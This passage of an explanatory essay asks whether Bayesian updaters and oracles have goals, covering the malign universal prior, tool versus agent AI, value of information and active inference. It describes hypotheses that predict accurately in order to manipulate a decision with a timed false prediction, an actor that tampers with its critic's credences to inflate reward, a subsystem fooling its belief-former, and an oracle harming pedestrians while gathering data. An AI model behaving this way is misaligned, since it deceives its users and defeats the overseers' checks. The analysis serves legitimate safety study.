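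1. The prior ignores running time, so a program that simulates a universe for billions of years loses no weight for being slow.
2. Some very short programs simulate worlds in which beings with preferences evolve.
3. Some of these beings discover that their physics is simple. They infer that a program containing them has noticeable weight in other people's priors, and they gain control of the parts of their world that such a program might read out as its output.
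4. They want to influence decisions in other worlds enough to spend resources on it.
5. They can work out what data the people making those decisions are likely to have, and can make their own world's output match it until the decision arrives.
6. Programs that predict the data in this roundabout way have at least as much total weight as those that predict it directly.

If all six are true, much of the updater's credence at the time of the decision will be in programs whose next output someone has chosen for its effects.

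Xu supports the second premise with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a method for reading out one cell would take about 16 bytes, with 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The data behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte. Half of the 16 bytes are for the starting pattern, which fits in an 8-by-8 square. Nobody has shown that a pattern that small can grow into a civilisation, and Xu admits to not being an expert, so the estimate is mostly intuition.

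Xu illustrates the third premise with our own world. Some program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control what this program predicts by moving iron. The program is too complicated to have much weight, but beings who understood their physics could look for places that simpler programs could read from, and could use many of them at once.

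The sixth premise is the most surprising, because simulating a second world seems like a long detour. Xu illustrates it with a version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add the command that runs it. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts our camera might run a different world whose inhabitants predict our camera.

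The beings' advantage would come from choosing for themselves which data to imitate. A direct program has to describe our physics and then pick out one camera in the universe, which may take a lot of bits. The beings can narrow down the data because they only care about data that will affect important decisions, made by people whose priors give the beings' world a large weight. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Considering only those decisions would then save the beings 30 to 40 bits. Each bit saved doubles a program's weight, so saving 40 bits multiplies it by about a trillion.

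Christiano added that the beings' lead should tend to grow. If they imitate the whole range of data that people feed into such predictors before important decisions, no other forecast can do better on average across those uses.

### Direct hypotheses as competitors

Xu argues that a program can make a million correct predictions and then a false one without containing an instruction to do so, so it need not be longer on that account than a program that only predicts correctly. The program contains only some physics and a way to read out a cell. Its inhabitants form the plan to be accurate and then deviate, just as humans form plans that don't appear in the laws of physics.

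*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* makes a better objection, against the third premise. In the usual set-up, a program calculates on one tape and writes its output on another, which it cannot read. Nothing in the simulated world depends on the output tape, so the inhabitants have no evidence about which parts of their world it copies. However clever they are, their guesses can't be better than the true odds. If they did suspect that their world was kept running because its output matched someone's data, most of them would want to leave everything alone.

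Christiano replies in the comments that the direct hypothesis has the same problem, because very few ways of reading a string out of a universe read the pixels of one camera on Earth. The inhabitants could write their message in star-sized clumps of matter, in the most energetic events in their universe and in a quadrillion cameras, and he thinks these together cover many more of the possible readouts than one camera does. This answers the claim that the inhabitants can't affect their output at all, but it doesn't establish the sixth premise. That premise depends on how two very small numbers compare, and nobody has calculated either.

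### The cost of computing

The Solomonoff prior does not penalize a hypothesis for requiring long calculations, but the simulated beings would have to do those calculations with the resources of their own world. Xu allows that they might decide this takes too much computing power and prefer to use that power for other things, but thinks some worlds would have plenty of it.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a 2024 post by nostalgebraist, raises a more basic difficulty. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program cannot use it or simulate anyone who does. Yet in the argument, they search for places where people use it. This would work only if understanding the prior well enough to control it took much less computation than using it. One reply is that such gaps are common, since fast and slow algorithms often solve the same problem, and that a malign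 hypothesis only needs a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it.

One could also change the prior. The speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run, which should count against programs that simulate a world long enough for life to evolve. Xu thinks this might help, but that the prior would not rule out a world with very fast inhabitants.

### A limit on total error

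Solomonoff induction has a guaranteed limit on its errors, which critics of the malign prior argument sometimes cite. As with the market of Kelly bettors, its total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most −ln w, where w is now the hypothesis's initial weight, as Sterkenburg shows. If the shortest description of the true process is L bits long and w is 2^−L, the limit is L × ln 2.

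This also limits squared error. When the true probability of a 1 is p and the updater's credence is q, its expected extra log loss on that bit is at least 2(p − q)². Adding up all the bits and dividing by 2 gives

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × L.

For a true process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most 347. A badly wrong prediction adds nearly 1, so there can be only a few hundred in the whole future, which seems to leave little room for manipulation.

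But the limit applies only to the total error, not to when the errors happen. Suppose the direct program is 1,000 bits long and a malign one is 990 bits long. They make the same predictions until the decision, so the malign program keeps 1,024 times as much weight. It then predicts a 0 when the true bit is 1, and the updater gives the truth a credence of only 1/1,025. Observing the true bit rules out the malign program permanently, but the mistake has added only about 1 to a total squared error that the limit allows to reach 347.

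Commenters on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) had this dispute. One preferred a computable version of the procedure, with limits on the length and running time of programs, and relied on its error bound to keep its predictions reasonable. Another replied that a program with a goal can stay well below the bound and delay a false prediction for any length of time. It could also confine its false predictions to the results of actions that nobody is likely to take, where no observation would expose them. The bound does not rule out either strategy, so it is a weak defence for anyone who depends on a few crucial predictions.

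A malign program that makes a deliberately false prediction loses all its credence. The beings inside it accept this because they want something other than credence, and conditionalisation removes that credence only after the prediction has been made.

### Recent doubts

Wyeth's essay is the latest of the ten posts collected on *Malign Prior Arguments*, a page last edited in February 2026. He used to think that the argument did not describe an attack. If Solomonoff induction reasons well and concludes that it may be in a simulation, perhaps we should conclude the same. He changed his mind because the prior leaves out our knowledge that anything making predictions about our universe is a physical part of it. Under that prior, the data could come from the inside of a star. Solomonoff induction therefore starts with a low probability of receiving data from a robot's sensors, and when it does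 receive such data, it gives extra credence to worlds whose inhabitants would have singled out those sensors. We would not find the data surprising, so we have no reason to give such worlds the same extra credence.

Even so, Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The other world has to be simple and produce intelligent life early, because a program needs extra bits to specify a very late time. Its inhabitants need a lot of computing power and a strong desire to influence worlds they will never visit, and they may have to coordinate with rivals in other simple worlds. The updater also gives them less credence each time they might have interfered but didn't. Wyeth quotes Wei Dai, who thinks they could avoid this loss by stopping old simulations and starting new ones that match everything observed so far. Wyeth answers that a hypothesis must also specify when the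 interference comes, and that moments that can be specified in few bits become rarer with time. The updater should eventually learn that nobody is interfering, though perhaps only after many years.

Others doubt that the problem has much to do with Solomonoff induction. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, says a more general argument could replace the part about Solomonoff induction. A review posted below Xu's essay lists three conditions that would be enough for the problem to arise: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the system's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what simple worlds contain. The three-hypothesis coin updater wouldn't meet the last condition however much data it received.

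The argument has no obvious logical error, but it depends on six untested premises, and the sixth is a comparison that nobody can carry out. It is therefore a poor basis for predicting what any real system will do. But the question of whether an updater has goals doesn't require the full argument, only that some hypotheses contain agents, which follows from the definition of Solomonoff induction.

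### Representing, running and being an agent

Suppose the coin belongs to a cheat who controls how it lands and has bet on heads. An updater could have a hypothesis about her that gives heads a probability of 0.9. This hypothesis represents an agent, but the updater stores only a number, and it would do the same multiplication if 0.9 stood for a bent coin. A biography of Napoleon also represents an agent without having goals of its own.

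Suppose the observations are chess moves, and one hypothesis is that the player is a particular chess program. To find out what this hypothesis predicts, the updater may have to run the program. The program is an agent by the informal definition, even when an updater runs it. The updater can therefore run an agent without sharing its goal. If the predicted move occurs, the updater raises its credence in the hypothesis, even if the move loses the game.

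Whether a system *is* an agent depends on how it selects its own outputs. The chess program selects a move for its effect on the game, but no part of the updater selects a credence for its effect on anything.

The chess case shows that the original argument's conclusion, that nothing in a pure updater is trying to do anything, is too strong. Premise 3, that no step considers alternative outputs, is true of the multiplication but false of a step that runs a chess program to get a likelihood. The argument still shows that the *updating* isn't trying to do anything. Whether something else in the machine is trying to do something depends on which hypotheses are on the list and how the machine calculates their predictions.

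In a malign hypothesis, simulated beings choose their program's output for its effect on whoever reads the forecast, which makes it harder to distinguish running an agent from being one. If their program has 99.9% of the credence, the forecast is almost exactly what they chose inside the machine. The whole machine could then be described as an agent with their goal, and that might even be the most useful description for someone who has to deal with it at that moment. But the rest of the machine does nothing to serve the goal, so the machine seems closer to running an agent than to being one. It removes the beings' program after one wrong bit, as it would any other, and makes its next forecast from whatever programs are left.

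It is also unclear whether Solomonoff induction runs any programs. M(x) is a number defined by what programs *would* output, and defining it doesn't require running them. Christiano accepts this, and describes the civilisation in his argument as "imagined or reasoned about" instead of simulated. A real system might reason in general terms about what the inhabitants of simple worlds would do, as a chess player anticipates an opponent without copying her brain. The inhabitants' preferences could then affect the system's forecasts even though it only represents them. Christiano notes that the inhabitants have a reason to act as his argument requires only if their choices are closely enough correlated with what the reasoner imagines, and the argument fails if no such beings reason this way.

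### What "purely epistemic" could mean

If an updater can run agents, it is less clear what it means for a system to only form beliefs. Demski and Byrnes discussed this in the comments on one of Demski's essays about how learning systems get feedback. Demski had remarked that there is no good notion of a "purely epistemic" system. Byrnes proposed that a system is purely epistemic if its updates depend on whether things are true or false, not on whether they are good or bad. Logical induction, in its original form, would qualify because its traders gain or lose influence according to which mathematical statements turn out to be true.

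Demski replied that this does not exclude agents. Feedback about truth removes hypotheses that predict badly, but a hypothesis that contains a planner can predict well. A rich enough list of hypotheses will include some of these, and they may come to use their predictions as actions. He suggested a stricter definition, under which no part of the system optimises for anything except accuracy, and accuracy means fitting the beliefs to the world without counting the beliefs' own effects on it. He did not recommend building such a system, because one that doesn't account for its own influence could accidentally make self-fulfilling forecasts.

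Byrnes preferred to set aside the problem of hypotheses that contain agents, because he thinks a capable AI doesn't need a list of hypotheses rich enough to include them. Planning can happen elsewhere in the system, so the part that forms beliefs could choose from a limited class of models, such as networks of variables linked by probabilities.

The two definitions give the same result for the coin updater but different results for a system that approximates Solomonoff induction by running programs. That system is purely epistemic by Byrnes's definition, because it removes programs only for being wrong. It is not purely epistemic by Demski's, because a chess program among its hypotheses optimises for checkmate. Byrnes's definition describes the update rule, and the original argument supports applying it to any pure updater. Demski's describes everything that happens inside the machine, so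 no argument about Bayes' rule alone can show that a machine meets it. An updater using Byrnes's limited class of models could meet Demski's definition, but only because its designer excluded planners from the class.

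## An oracle that must choose what to compute and observe

A pure updater is given its observations and has unlimited time to compute. Any real system has limited time and can't observe everything, so something has to determine which observations it makes and which calculations it carries out. If making those choices requires a goal, then only an idealised updater can lack one.

### The debate about oracles

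Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* that even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to plan how to acquire knowledge, distil its sensor data, choose one answer from all possible responses and, if it is to become very capable, improve its own code. People who propose building an oracle often say that it wouldn't need any goals. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook the need because answering questions feels effortless. When you tell someone the time, for example, you don't notice that you wanted to answer, or that you relied on a watch you had bought and on the skill of turning your head, which you learned as a baby.

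He supports this by pointing out that good answers are a tiny target among all the states a computer's memory could be in, so hitting it takes a powerful optimisation process. He says one can quibble about terminology, but the optimisation has to be there. The quibble matters for the pure updater, because the posteriors 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 are also a tiny target among all possible triples of numbers, and the updater hits it by multiplying, without considering any other triple. Similarly, the watch is precise because people in a factory made it so, and it isn't trying to tell the time. The argument from small targets therefore shows that optimisation happened somewhere, possibly before anyone switched the system on. Planning how to acquire knowledge is a harder case, because the system would have to do that while it runs.

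In 2011, a commenter on an online forum called the argument simply wrong. He imagined a box that prints the exact Solomonoff probability of the next bit, and saw no reason for it to manipulate its reader. (He later accepted that a computable predictor might notice its own influence and make self-fulfilling forecasts.) But the box is given all its data and has unlimited computing power, so it is a pure updater. The example shows that prediction doesn't require a goal, but leaves open whether a predictor that must choose what to observe and compute needs one.

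Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar case about more ordinary software. In a 2011 conversation with Tallinn, he suggested that a computer able to calculate how the world would respond to different actions could report its results instead of acting on them. His 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's institute, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes, gives the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but, he says, has no utility that it seeks to maximise.

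By the informal definition of an agent, Google Maps seems closer to the chess program than to the updater, since it compares routes by travel time and shows the fastest. It doesn't decide which traffic data to collect, but another participant in the debate imagined a "SuperMaps" that does. Asked for the fastest route from New York to Albany, SuperMaps diverts several self-driving cars to measure the traffic, and they run over pedestrians. His remedy was to let the program use only data already gathered and have an engineer decide what else to collect. A person with goals then chooses the evidence instead of the program.

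A fixed schedule also works, and needs no engineer once it is running. A program that approximates Solomonoff induction could give each hypothesis a share of the computer's time that depends only on its length, such as 1/32 for a 5-bit program. Nothing would compare the hypotheses by how useful they are to run. Byrnes has suggested an oracle with a similar limit, though he says how to build it is an open question. It searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and prints its best guess, without modelling the effects of printing it. He argues that it could never deceive or manipulate anyone, because both require thinking about the effects of one's words. It could still contribute to a bank run by accident, like the updater at the newspaper.

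Byrnes's oracle runs for a fixed number of steps, but that doesn't determine which steps it takes. If it picks each step by estimating which line of thought would most improve its answer, it is selecting steps for their effects, even if the only effects it considers are inside its own memory. Searching in a fixed order would avoid this selection but waste most of the steps.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* bases a more practical argument on that waste. It claims only that systems with goals will do better, whereas *Dreams of Friendliness* claims that an oracle must have goals. The same algorithms that learn how to act can learn which data to study, how long to study them and how to run calculations more efficiently, so agents should be better even at pure inference. One critic answered that most of the intelligence in current systems comes from training very large models on fixed data,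 which is hard to beat. Even if inquirers without goals are at a disadvantage, that does not make them impossible.

### A label or a toss

Suppose the three-hypothesis coin has an accurate label underneath, marked "fair" or "not fair". A system with a credence of 1/3 in each bias may either read the label or toss the coin once.

The statistician Dennis Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), proposed a way to compare such options. It uses Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy, which for a set of credences p is

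Σ p × log₂(1/p).

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Three credences of 1/3 have an entropy of 1.585 bits. Lindley's measure equals the expected drop in entropy from an observation. There is a 1/3 chance that the label reads "fair", which leaves no uncertainty about the bias, and a 2/3 chance that it reads "not fair", which leaves two equally probable biases and so one bit. The average remaining entropy is 0.667 bits, so the label is expected to provide 0.918 bits. Either result of the toss leaves 1.400 bits of entropy, so the toss provides only 0.185 bits.

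By this measure, the system should read the label. But suppose a bettor is about to stake one unit at even odds on the next toss, on whichever side she likes. If the label reads "fair", her credence in heads is 0.5. If it reads "not fair", she divides her credence equally between 0.2 and 0.8, and her credence in heads is still 0.5, so the label can't help her bet. If she tosses the coin instead and it lands heads, her credence in another head is 0.62, and a bet on heads has expected winnings of 0.62 − 0.38, or 0.24. If it lands tails, a bet on tails has the same expected winnings.

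Someone else might bet, also at even odds, on whether the coin is fair. Without further evidence, he would bet that it isn't, with expected winnings of 0.333. The label makes him certain to win, which adds 0.667. One toss adds nothing, because his credence that the coin is fair stays at 1/3 whichever way it lands.

| What the observation is for | Label | One toss |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the bias, in bits | 0.918 | 0.185 |
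| Information about the next toss, in bits | 0 | 0.042 |
| Extra winnings from a bet on the next toss | 0 | 0.24 |
| Extra winnings from a bet on fairness | 0.667 | 0 |

Lindley intended the measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", so the fact that the first bettor should ignore it doesn't count against him. The second row gives more reason to doubt that wanting knowledge is neutral between purposes. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) distinguishes information about a parameter, such as the coin's bias, from information about a prediction, such as the next toss. In this example the observations rank in opposite orders for the two kinds of information, so someone who only wants knowledge still has to decide what to learn about.

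Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that there seems to be no universal agreement on what counts as a valid measure of information, and sets out minimum requirements for one. Some comparisons come out the same under any valid measure. For example, two tosses are at least as good as one for any decision, if the second takes no extra resources, because one can always ignore it. No such ranking holds between the label and the toss, as the two bettors show. A system could still choose between them without a ranking, for instance by always taking the option listed first, but it can't choose well unless somebody specifies what the observation is for.

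### The value of free evidence

If both observations were free and the system could make both, it wouldn't have to choose between them, but it is less obvious why it should make either. The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised this as an objection to Carnap's view that probabilities are purely logical. A credence of 0.333 in the 0.8 hypothesis is correct given no tosses, and 0.533 is correct given one head, but nothing in the logic of probability makes the second credence better than the first.

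I. J. Good answered Ayer in a three-page note in 1967, with a proof that relies on decisions. Let a stand for the available acts, e for the possible results of an observation and EU for expected utility. Someone who decides now can expect

max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e),

because she has to pick one act for every result. Someone who looks first can expect

Σ P(e) × max over a of EU(a | e),

because she can pick the best act for each result. The second quantity can't be smaller, and it is larger if some result would lead her to a better act. For the bettor on the next toss, the first quantity is 0 and the second is 0.24. Good was not the first to prove this. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note that appeared in print long after his death, contains an earlier proof that free information pays in expectation.

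The theorem assumes that looking doesn't itself reduce utility, that it doesn't affect whatever the outcomes of the acts depend on, and that the person will conditionalise on the result. It also assumes precise credences and utilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't carry over to people whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, under the plausible theories of how such people should decide.

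Good's answer to Ayer is that evidence is valuable only for what it lets people achieve. The Zen monk, who values every outcome equally, expects the same utility whether or not he looks before deciding, so free evidence is worth nothing to him. Good's theorem assumes conditionalisation, but it gives a pure updater no reason to turn the coin over.

### Choosing calculations

An oracle can rank calculations in much the same way as observations. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory that treats each computation as an action. Its value is how much it is expected to improve the eventual decision, minus any loss caused by the delay.

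Suppose the bettor on the next toss has a log of three earlier tosses of the same coin. She hasn't looked at any of them yet, and processing each entry costs her 0.03 units. The first entry is clearly worth processing, because it adds 0.24 to her expected winnings. If it is a head, the second entry seems worthless. Another head would leave her betting on heads, as she would have anyway, and a tail would put her back at 0.5, where no bet is worth making. (Lindley's measure still credits the second entry with 0.143 bits.)

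However, a tie makes the third entry useful, since that entry would raise her credence in one side to 0.60. The probability of a tie is 0.38. With the option to continue, the second entry is worth 0.077, and the average cost is 0.041, including the third entry when she needs it. She should therefore process the second entry, but she will realise this only if she thinks two steps ahead.

Thinking two steps ahead is also a calculation, and it might take more computation than it saves. Somebody who tried to justify every calculation before doing it would never begin. So even a goal-directed reasoner can use its goals to choose only some of its steps, and must carry out others without first selecting them for their benefits. A pure updater with a log selects none of its steps this way, and it processes all three entries however much computation they require.

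### Whether information gain is a goal

Suppose an engineer adds a routine that calculates 0.918 for the label and 0.185 for the toss, and then reads the label because its value is higher. The enlarged system is an agent by the informal definition, and its goal is to change its own credences. A system with accuracy as its goal would also read the label, because that cuts the expected Brier penalty from 0.667 to 0.333, whereas a toss only cuts it to 0.587. The pure updater neither reads the label nor makes the toss, which is further evidence that accuracy isn't its goal.

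The routine's goal depends on how the engineer defines the gain. Suppose a button sets the system's credence that the coin is fair to 1, whatever the coin's actual bias. If the routine seeks the lowest possible entropy, it will press the button, because doing so removes all 1.585 bits of uncertainty. By Lindley's measure, pressing the button provides no information, because the result doesn't depend on the bias.

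Ranking observations by how *surprising* they are expected to be gives another goal. Once the oracle has read the label "fair", each further toss is maximally unpredictable but gives no information about the bias. An oracle seeking surprise would therefore keep tossing forever, while one seeking information about the bias would stop. Researchers who build curious machines know this problem well. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes how agents rewarded for the current size of their errors can get stuck in highly unpredictable places, and cites a 2007 design that instead seeks places where its errors are expected to shrink.

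Gershman calls an objective a subjective function when it depends on the agent's own state and not on a task that someone has set. Information gain fits this description because it depends on the system's own credences and disappears as the system learns. A system that was already 99% confident that the coin was fair would expect only 0.08 bits from the label. Someone might object that information gain therefore isn't a real goal, but Gershman's paper is about objectives that depend on the agent in this way.

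His main example is expected prediction error, which concerns reward and not information. An agent sets itself a target, such as the end of a maze, and estimates how much reward it will get by pursuing it, with later rewards counting for less. At each step it compares its previous estimate with the reward it has received plus its new estimate, and the difference is the prediction error. When one adds up the expected errors, with the same discount for later ones, the estimates in between cancel out. The total is

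V − V̂,

where V is the reward the agent will really get on average and V̂ is its estimate at the start. (The estimates must stay fixed, or nearly so, during the sum.) If V is 0.8 and V̂ is 0.5, the target scores 0.3, and the agent goes for it. Once the agent has learned the right value, the score is 0 and it looks for something new. If it starts with an overestimate of 0.9, the score is −0.1, and it has a reason not to find out.

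Gershman uses this to explain why people sometimes avoid information. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic testing. A seeker of information would take the test. The two objectives both depend on the agent's own state, yet they recommend opposite actions, as different goals often do. Gershman says that the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm, and the psychological evidence is suggestive at best, but the comparison needs only the definitions. Hunger also depends on the state of whoever has it and goes away when satisfied, and nobody doubts that a hungry animal has the goal of eating. Ranking by information gain seems to be a goal in the same way. (Active inference includes a similar term in expected free energy, the quantity by which it ranks actions.)

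Gershman also writes that learning differs from other processes by improving performance as measured by an objective function. That function can be a standard that only an observer applies, like the client's standard for photographs, so the pure updater could learn in this sense without having an objective itself.

### A protected layer for belief

The enlarged system has a part that chooses what to observe and a part that conditionalises on the result. *The Credit Assignment Problem* suggests that a division like this may be unavoidable in anything that learns to act. A predictor can adjust its predictions towards whatever it observes. But an agent that takes an important action at step 12 might not receive the payoff until step 32, after it has taken many other actions, and it doesn't know which of them led to the payoff.

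One common solution in machine learning is to train two components. The "critic" learns to predict how much reward is still to come by comparing its predictions with what happens. The "actor" learns only from the critic, and it learns to take actions that raise the critic's prediction.

This works only if the actor can't tamper with the critic. Suppose an actor buys 60-cent tickets that pay a dollar on heads, and the credence in heads is 0.62. The critic predicts a profit of 2 cents per ticket. If the actor could overwrite the credence with 1, the predicted profit would rise to 40 cents, and the actor would learn to overwrite it more often, even though the tickets would be worth no more. Demski concludes that the part that forms beliefs needs protection from the part that acts.

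He found this troubling because one part then seems to aim to maximise utility and the other to maximise accuracy, which makes two agents instead of one. If he was right, an agent would be doing the conditionalising after all. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a similar design, in which an "epistemic subsystem" wants accurate beliefs and an "instrumental subsystem" that becomes capable enough may try to fool it. But they add that it isn't particularly realistic to treat the two as separate agents with their own goals.

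Byrnes replied to Demski that he thinks of his own belief-forming system as a tool, like his pocket calculator, that helps him achieve his goals without having to share them. An accountant needs her calculator to show 56 for 7 × 8, and she would be foolish to rewire it to show larger profits, but her need for accuracy doesn't give the calculator a goal. Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary sequence predictor follows a set procedure that happens to increase accuracy, rather than searching through possible beliefs for the most accurate ones. Demski agreed that he had overdramatised, and redescribed the design as an agent built on infrastructure that isn't an agent. He still held that the infrastructure needs protection, which can be true even if it has no goals.

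It is also uncertain whether learning to act requires the division. Demski calls this part of the essay conjectural and gives evolution as an exception. In the comments, he accepted another possible exception, a simple method that credits every recent action with each reward and relies on the mistakes averaging out. That method may work only in environments where similar situations recur.

Even a perfectly protected updater depends on whoever chooses its evidence. Suppose the choosing part has the goal of making the updater more than 50% confident in the 0.8 hypothesis, perhaps because a customer will then buy the coin. It should choose the toss, which raises that credence to 0.533 half the time, because the label can't raise it above 0.5. But the choosing part can't raise the credence on average. The toss leads to 0.533 or 0.133 with equal probability, and the label to 0.5 with probability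 2/3 and otherwise to 0, so in both cases the average stays at the initial 0.333. This holds for any observation, as long as the updater conditionalises on everything it is shown, including how the choosing part decides what to show it.

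## Active inference: an updater with beliefs about its own actions

The oracle had one part that chose what to observe and another that updated on the result. The most ambitious reply to the argument that updaters have no goals is that choosing an action is itself a form of Bayesian updating, so the choosing part is nothing extra. A system can have credences about what it will do next, update them by Bayes' rule like any others, and use motors to carry out whichever action comes out as probable.

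### Conditioning on a warm room

Suppose a system can switch on either a strong heater or a weak one, and starts with a credence of 1/2 that it will use each. The strong heater makes the room warm with probability 0.9 and the weak one with probability 0.3. Conditioning on "the room will be warm" multiplies the two credences by 0.9 and 0.3, which gives 0.45 and 0.15. After rescaling the credences to sum to 1, the credence that the system will use the strong heater is 0.75.

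If the motors pick a heater at random with these probabilities, the room will be warm 75% of the time instead of 60%. If they always switch on the more probable heater, it will be warm 90% of the time.

Researchers call this planning as inference. In *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017), the planner conditions on its starting state and the goal, and infers the actions in between. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) describes a related method for longer plans, which works backwards from an intended final state and rules out actions inconsistent with reaching it.

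The arithmetic is the same as for the coin, but nobody has observed a warm room. The system treats a wanted outcome as evidence, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which outcome to pick. If the system had conditioned on a cold room, its credence in the strong heater would have been 0.125, and the same motors would have left the room cold most of the time.

The link to the motors is also new. If someone swaps the wires, the credence stays at 0.75 but the room is warm only 45% of the time. *Math for AI safety* gives a similar example in which someone connects a thermostat's output to an air conditioner, so each drop in temperature triggers more cooling.

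Given the wanted outcome and the right wiring, the system selects a heater because of what the heater will do, so it is an agent by the informal definition. But its goal comes from the instruction to condition on warmth. That instruction functions as a preference, which a pure updater lacks according to the argument from a missing role.

Conditioning on a wish can also change the system's credences about things it has not observed. Suppose the window is equally likely to be open or shut. If it is shut, the strong heater always warms the room and the weak one does so 60% of the time. If it is open, the strong heater warms the room 80% of the time and the weak one never does. The averages are still 0.9 and 0.3, so the plan is the same. But conditioning on a warm room also raises the credence that the window is shut from 0.5 to 0.667, although nobody has looked at the window. Keeping that number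 as a belief about the window would be wishful thinking. To avoid this, the system has to keep the credences it plans with separate from the ones it uses to describe the world.

### Goals that come in degrees

A goal may cover several outcomes, some better than others. Gottwald and Braun (2020) compare ways of handling this in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*. The most direct is to assign each outcome a desired probability, work out which actions each outcome would indicate, and average the results.

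Suppose the desired probabilities are 0.8 for 21°C and 0.2 for 19°C. An experimental heater reaches 21°C one time in a hundred and otherwise leaves the room freezing, while an ordinary heater always reaches 19°C. Only the experimental heater produces 21°C, so conditioning on 21°C gives that heater a credence of 1. Weighting the two outcomes by their desired probabilities lowers this credence to 0.8, so the system will usually switch on a heater that almost always fails. Gottwald and Braun explain that this method picks a target by how desirable it is and ignores whether the system can achieve it.

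Other researchers add a "success" variable to the model and condition on that instead. If success has probability 0.8 at 21°C, 0.2 at 19°C and zero in a freezing room, the experimental heater succeeds with probability 0.008 and the ordinary one with probability 0.2. Conditioning on success then gives the experimental heater a credence of only 0.04.

Treating "success" as an observation is much more sensible, but no sensor detects it. In the version Gottwald and Braun describe, the designer sets the probability of success given an outcome to eʳ, where r is the reward for that outcome and is at most zero. The model therefore contains a utility function in the form of a likelihood.

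### Free energy for perception and for action

Active inference is the theory, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, that living things perceive and act by the same kind of process. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit explains the idea in Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. The brain constantly predicts its sensory input. If my brain predicts that I will be holding a cup of tea and I'm not, it can reduce the error by changing the prediction or by moving my hand to pick up the cup.

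For perception, the theory uses variational free energy, the quantity F that the coin's posterior minimises. This part is Bayes' rule or an approximation to it. But F scores credences against an observation that has already arrived, so it can't compare actions whose results are still to come. For those, the theory uses expected free energy. For each policy, or course of action, *Math for AI safety* gives it as

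G = (expected value of −ln g(x)) − (expected information),

where x is an observation that the policy may lead to. The goal distribution g states how probable each observation would be if things went as the system prefers. The information is Lindley's measure of what the observation would reveal about the hidden state of the world. Low values of G are better.

Suppose g gives "warm" a probability of 0.95 and "cold" 0.05, and an accurate thermometer will show which it is. The table adds a third heater that always works. Information is in nats, which use ln instead of log₂.

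| Heater | Chance of warmth | Expected −ln g | Information | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.346 | 0.325 | 0.021 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 2.112 | 0.611 | 1.502 |
| Infallible | 1 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.051 |

The system then gives each policy a credence proportional to e⁻ᴳ. If only the first two heaters are available, its credence that it will use the strong one is 0.81.

The infallible heater scores slightly worse than the strong one. With an accurate thermometer, G equals the KL divergence of the predicted observations from the goal distribution, and by that measure a 100% chance of warmth is further from 95% than a 90% chance is. Gottwald and Braun point out that under the most popular form of active inference, a system tries to match the desired distribution when its observations are reliable. A system that maximised expected utility would choose the infallible heater.

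*Math for AI safety* (September 2026) compares this "active predictor" with the utility maximiser. Both have a model of how actions change the world and how the world produces observations. The maximiser also has a utility function, where the predictor has g. If we define the utility of an observation as ln g(x), minimising the first term of G is the same as maximising expected utility, and we can write any bounded utility function on observations this way, up to a constant. The two differ in the information term, because a maximiser values information only for the decisions it will improve.

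This translation is elegant, but it suggests that g is a utility function in another notation. The system predicted 0.9, 0.3 and 1 for the three heaters, so 0.95 wasn't a prediction about any of them.

### What Bayes' rule contributes

An active predictor can use Bayes' rule to update its credences about the hidden state, and the rest of probability theory to work out what to expect under each policy. Active inference adds the goal distribution, the formula for G, the rule that makes policies with a low G probable, and the link to the motors.

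Even supporters disagree about the formula. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) asks how to evaluate expected free energy and calls a common assumption needlessly restrictive. Gottwald and Braun argue that variational inference doesn't determine how to combine a goal distribution with a model of the world, and that the proposals for doing so behave very differently in simple simulations. In the most popular proposal, changing the credences also changes the target they are supposed to fit, so perception and action together are not a single inference.

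*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) offers a better unification. It proves that minimising one variational free energy can reduce the expected value of G while limiting how far beliefs change. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) notes that the proof supplies no explicit algorithm, and develops one. So planning of this kind can be a form of approximate Bayesian inference. However, the theorem requires a model to which someone has added a "preference prior" and further priors that favour gathering information, so the inference determines how to act on the preferences but doesn't produce them.

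The formula for F alone also doesn't establish agency. When credences match the exact posterior, F equals −ln P(E), the surprise at the evidence. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) warns that this identity is not evidence that a physical system has an explicit model, updates any beliefs or minimises anything.

### The dark room

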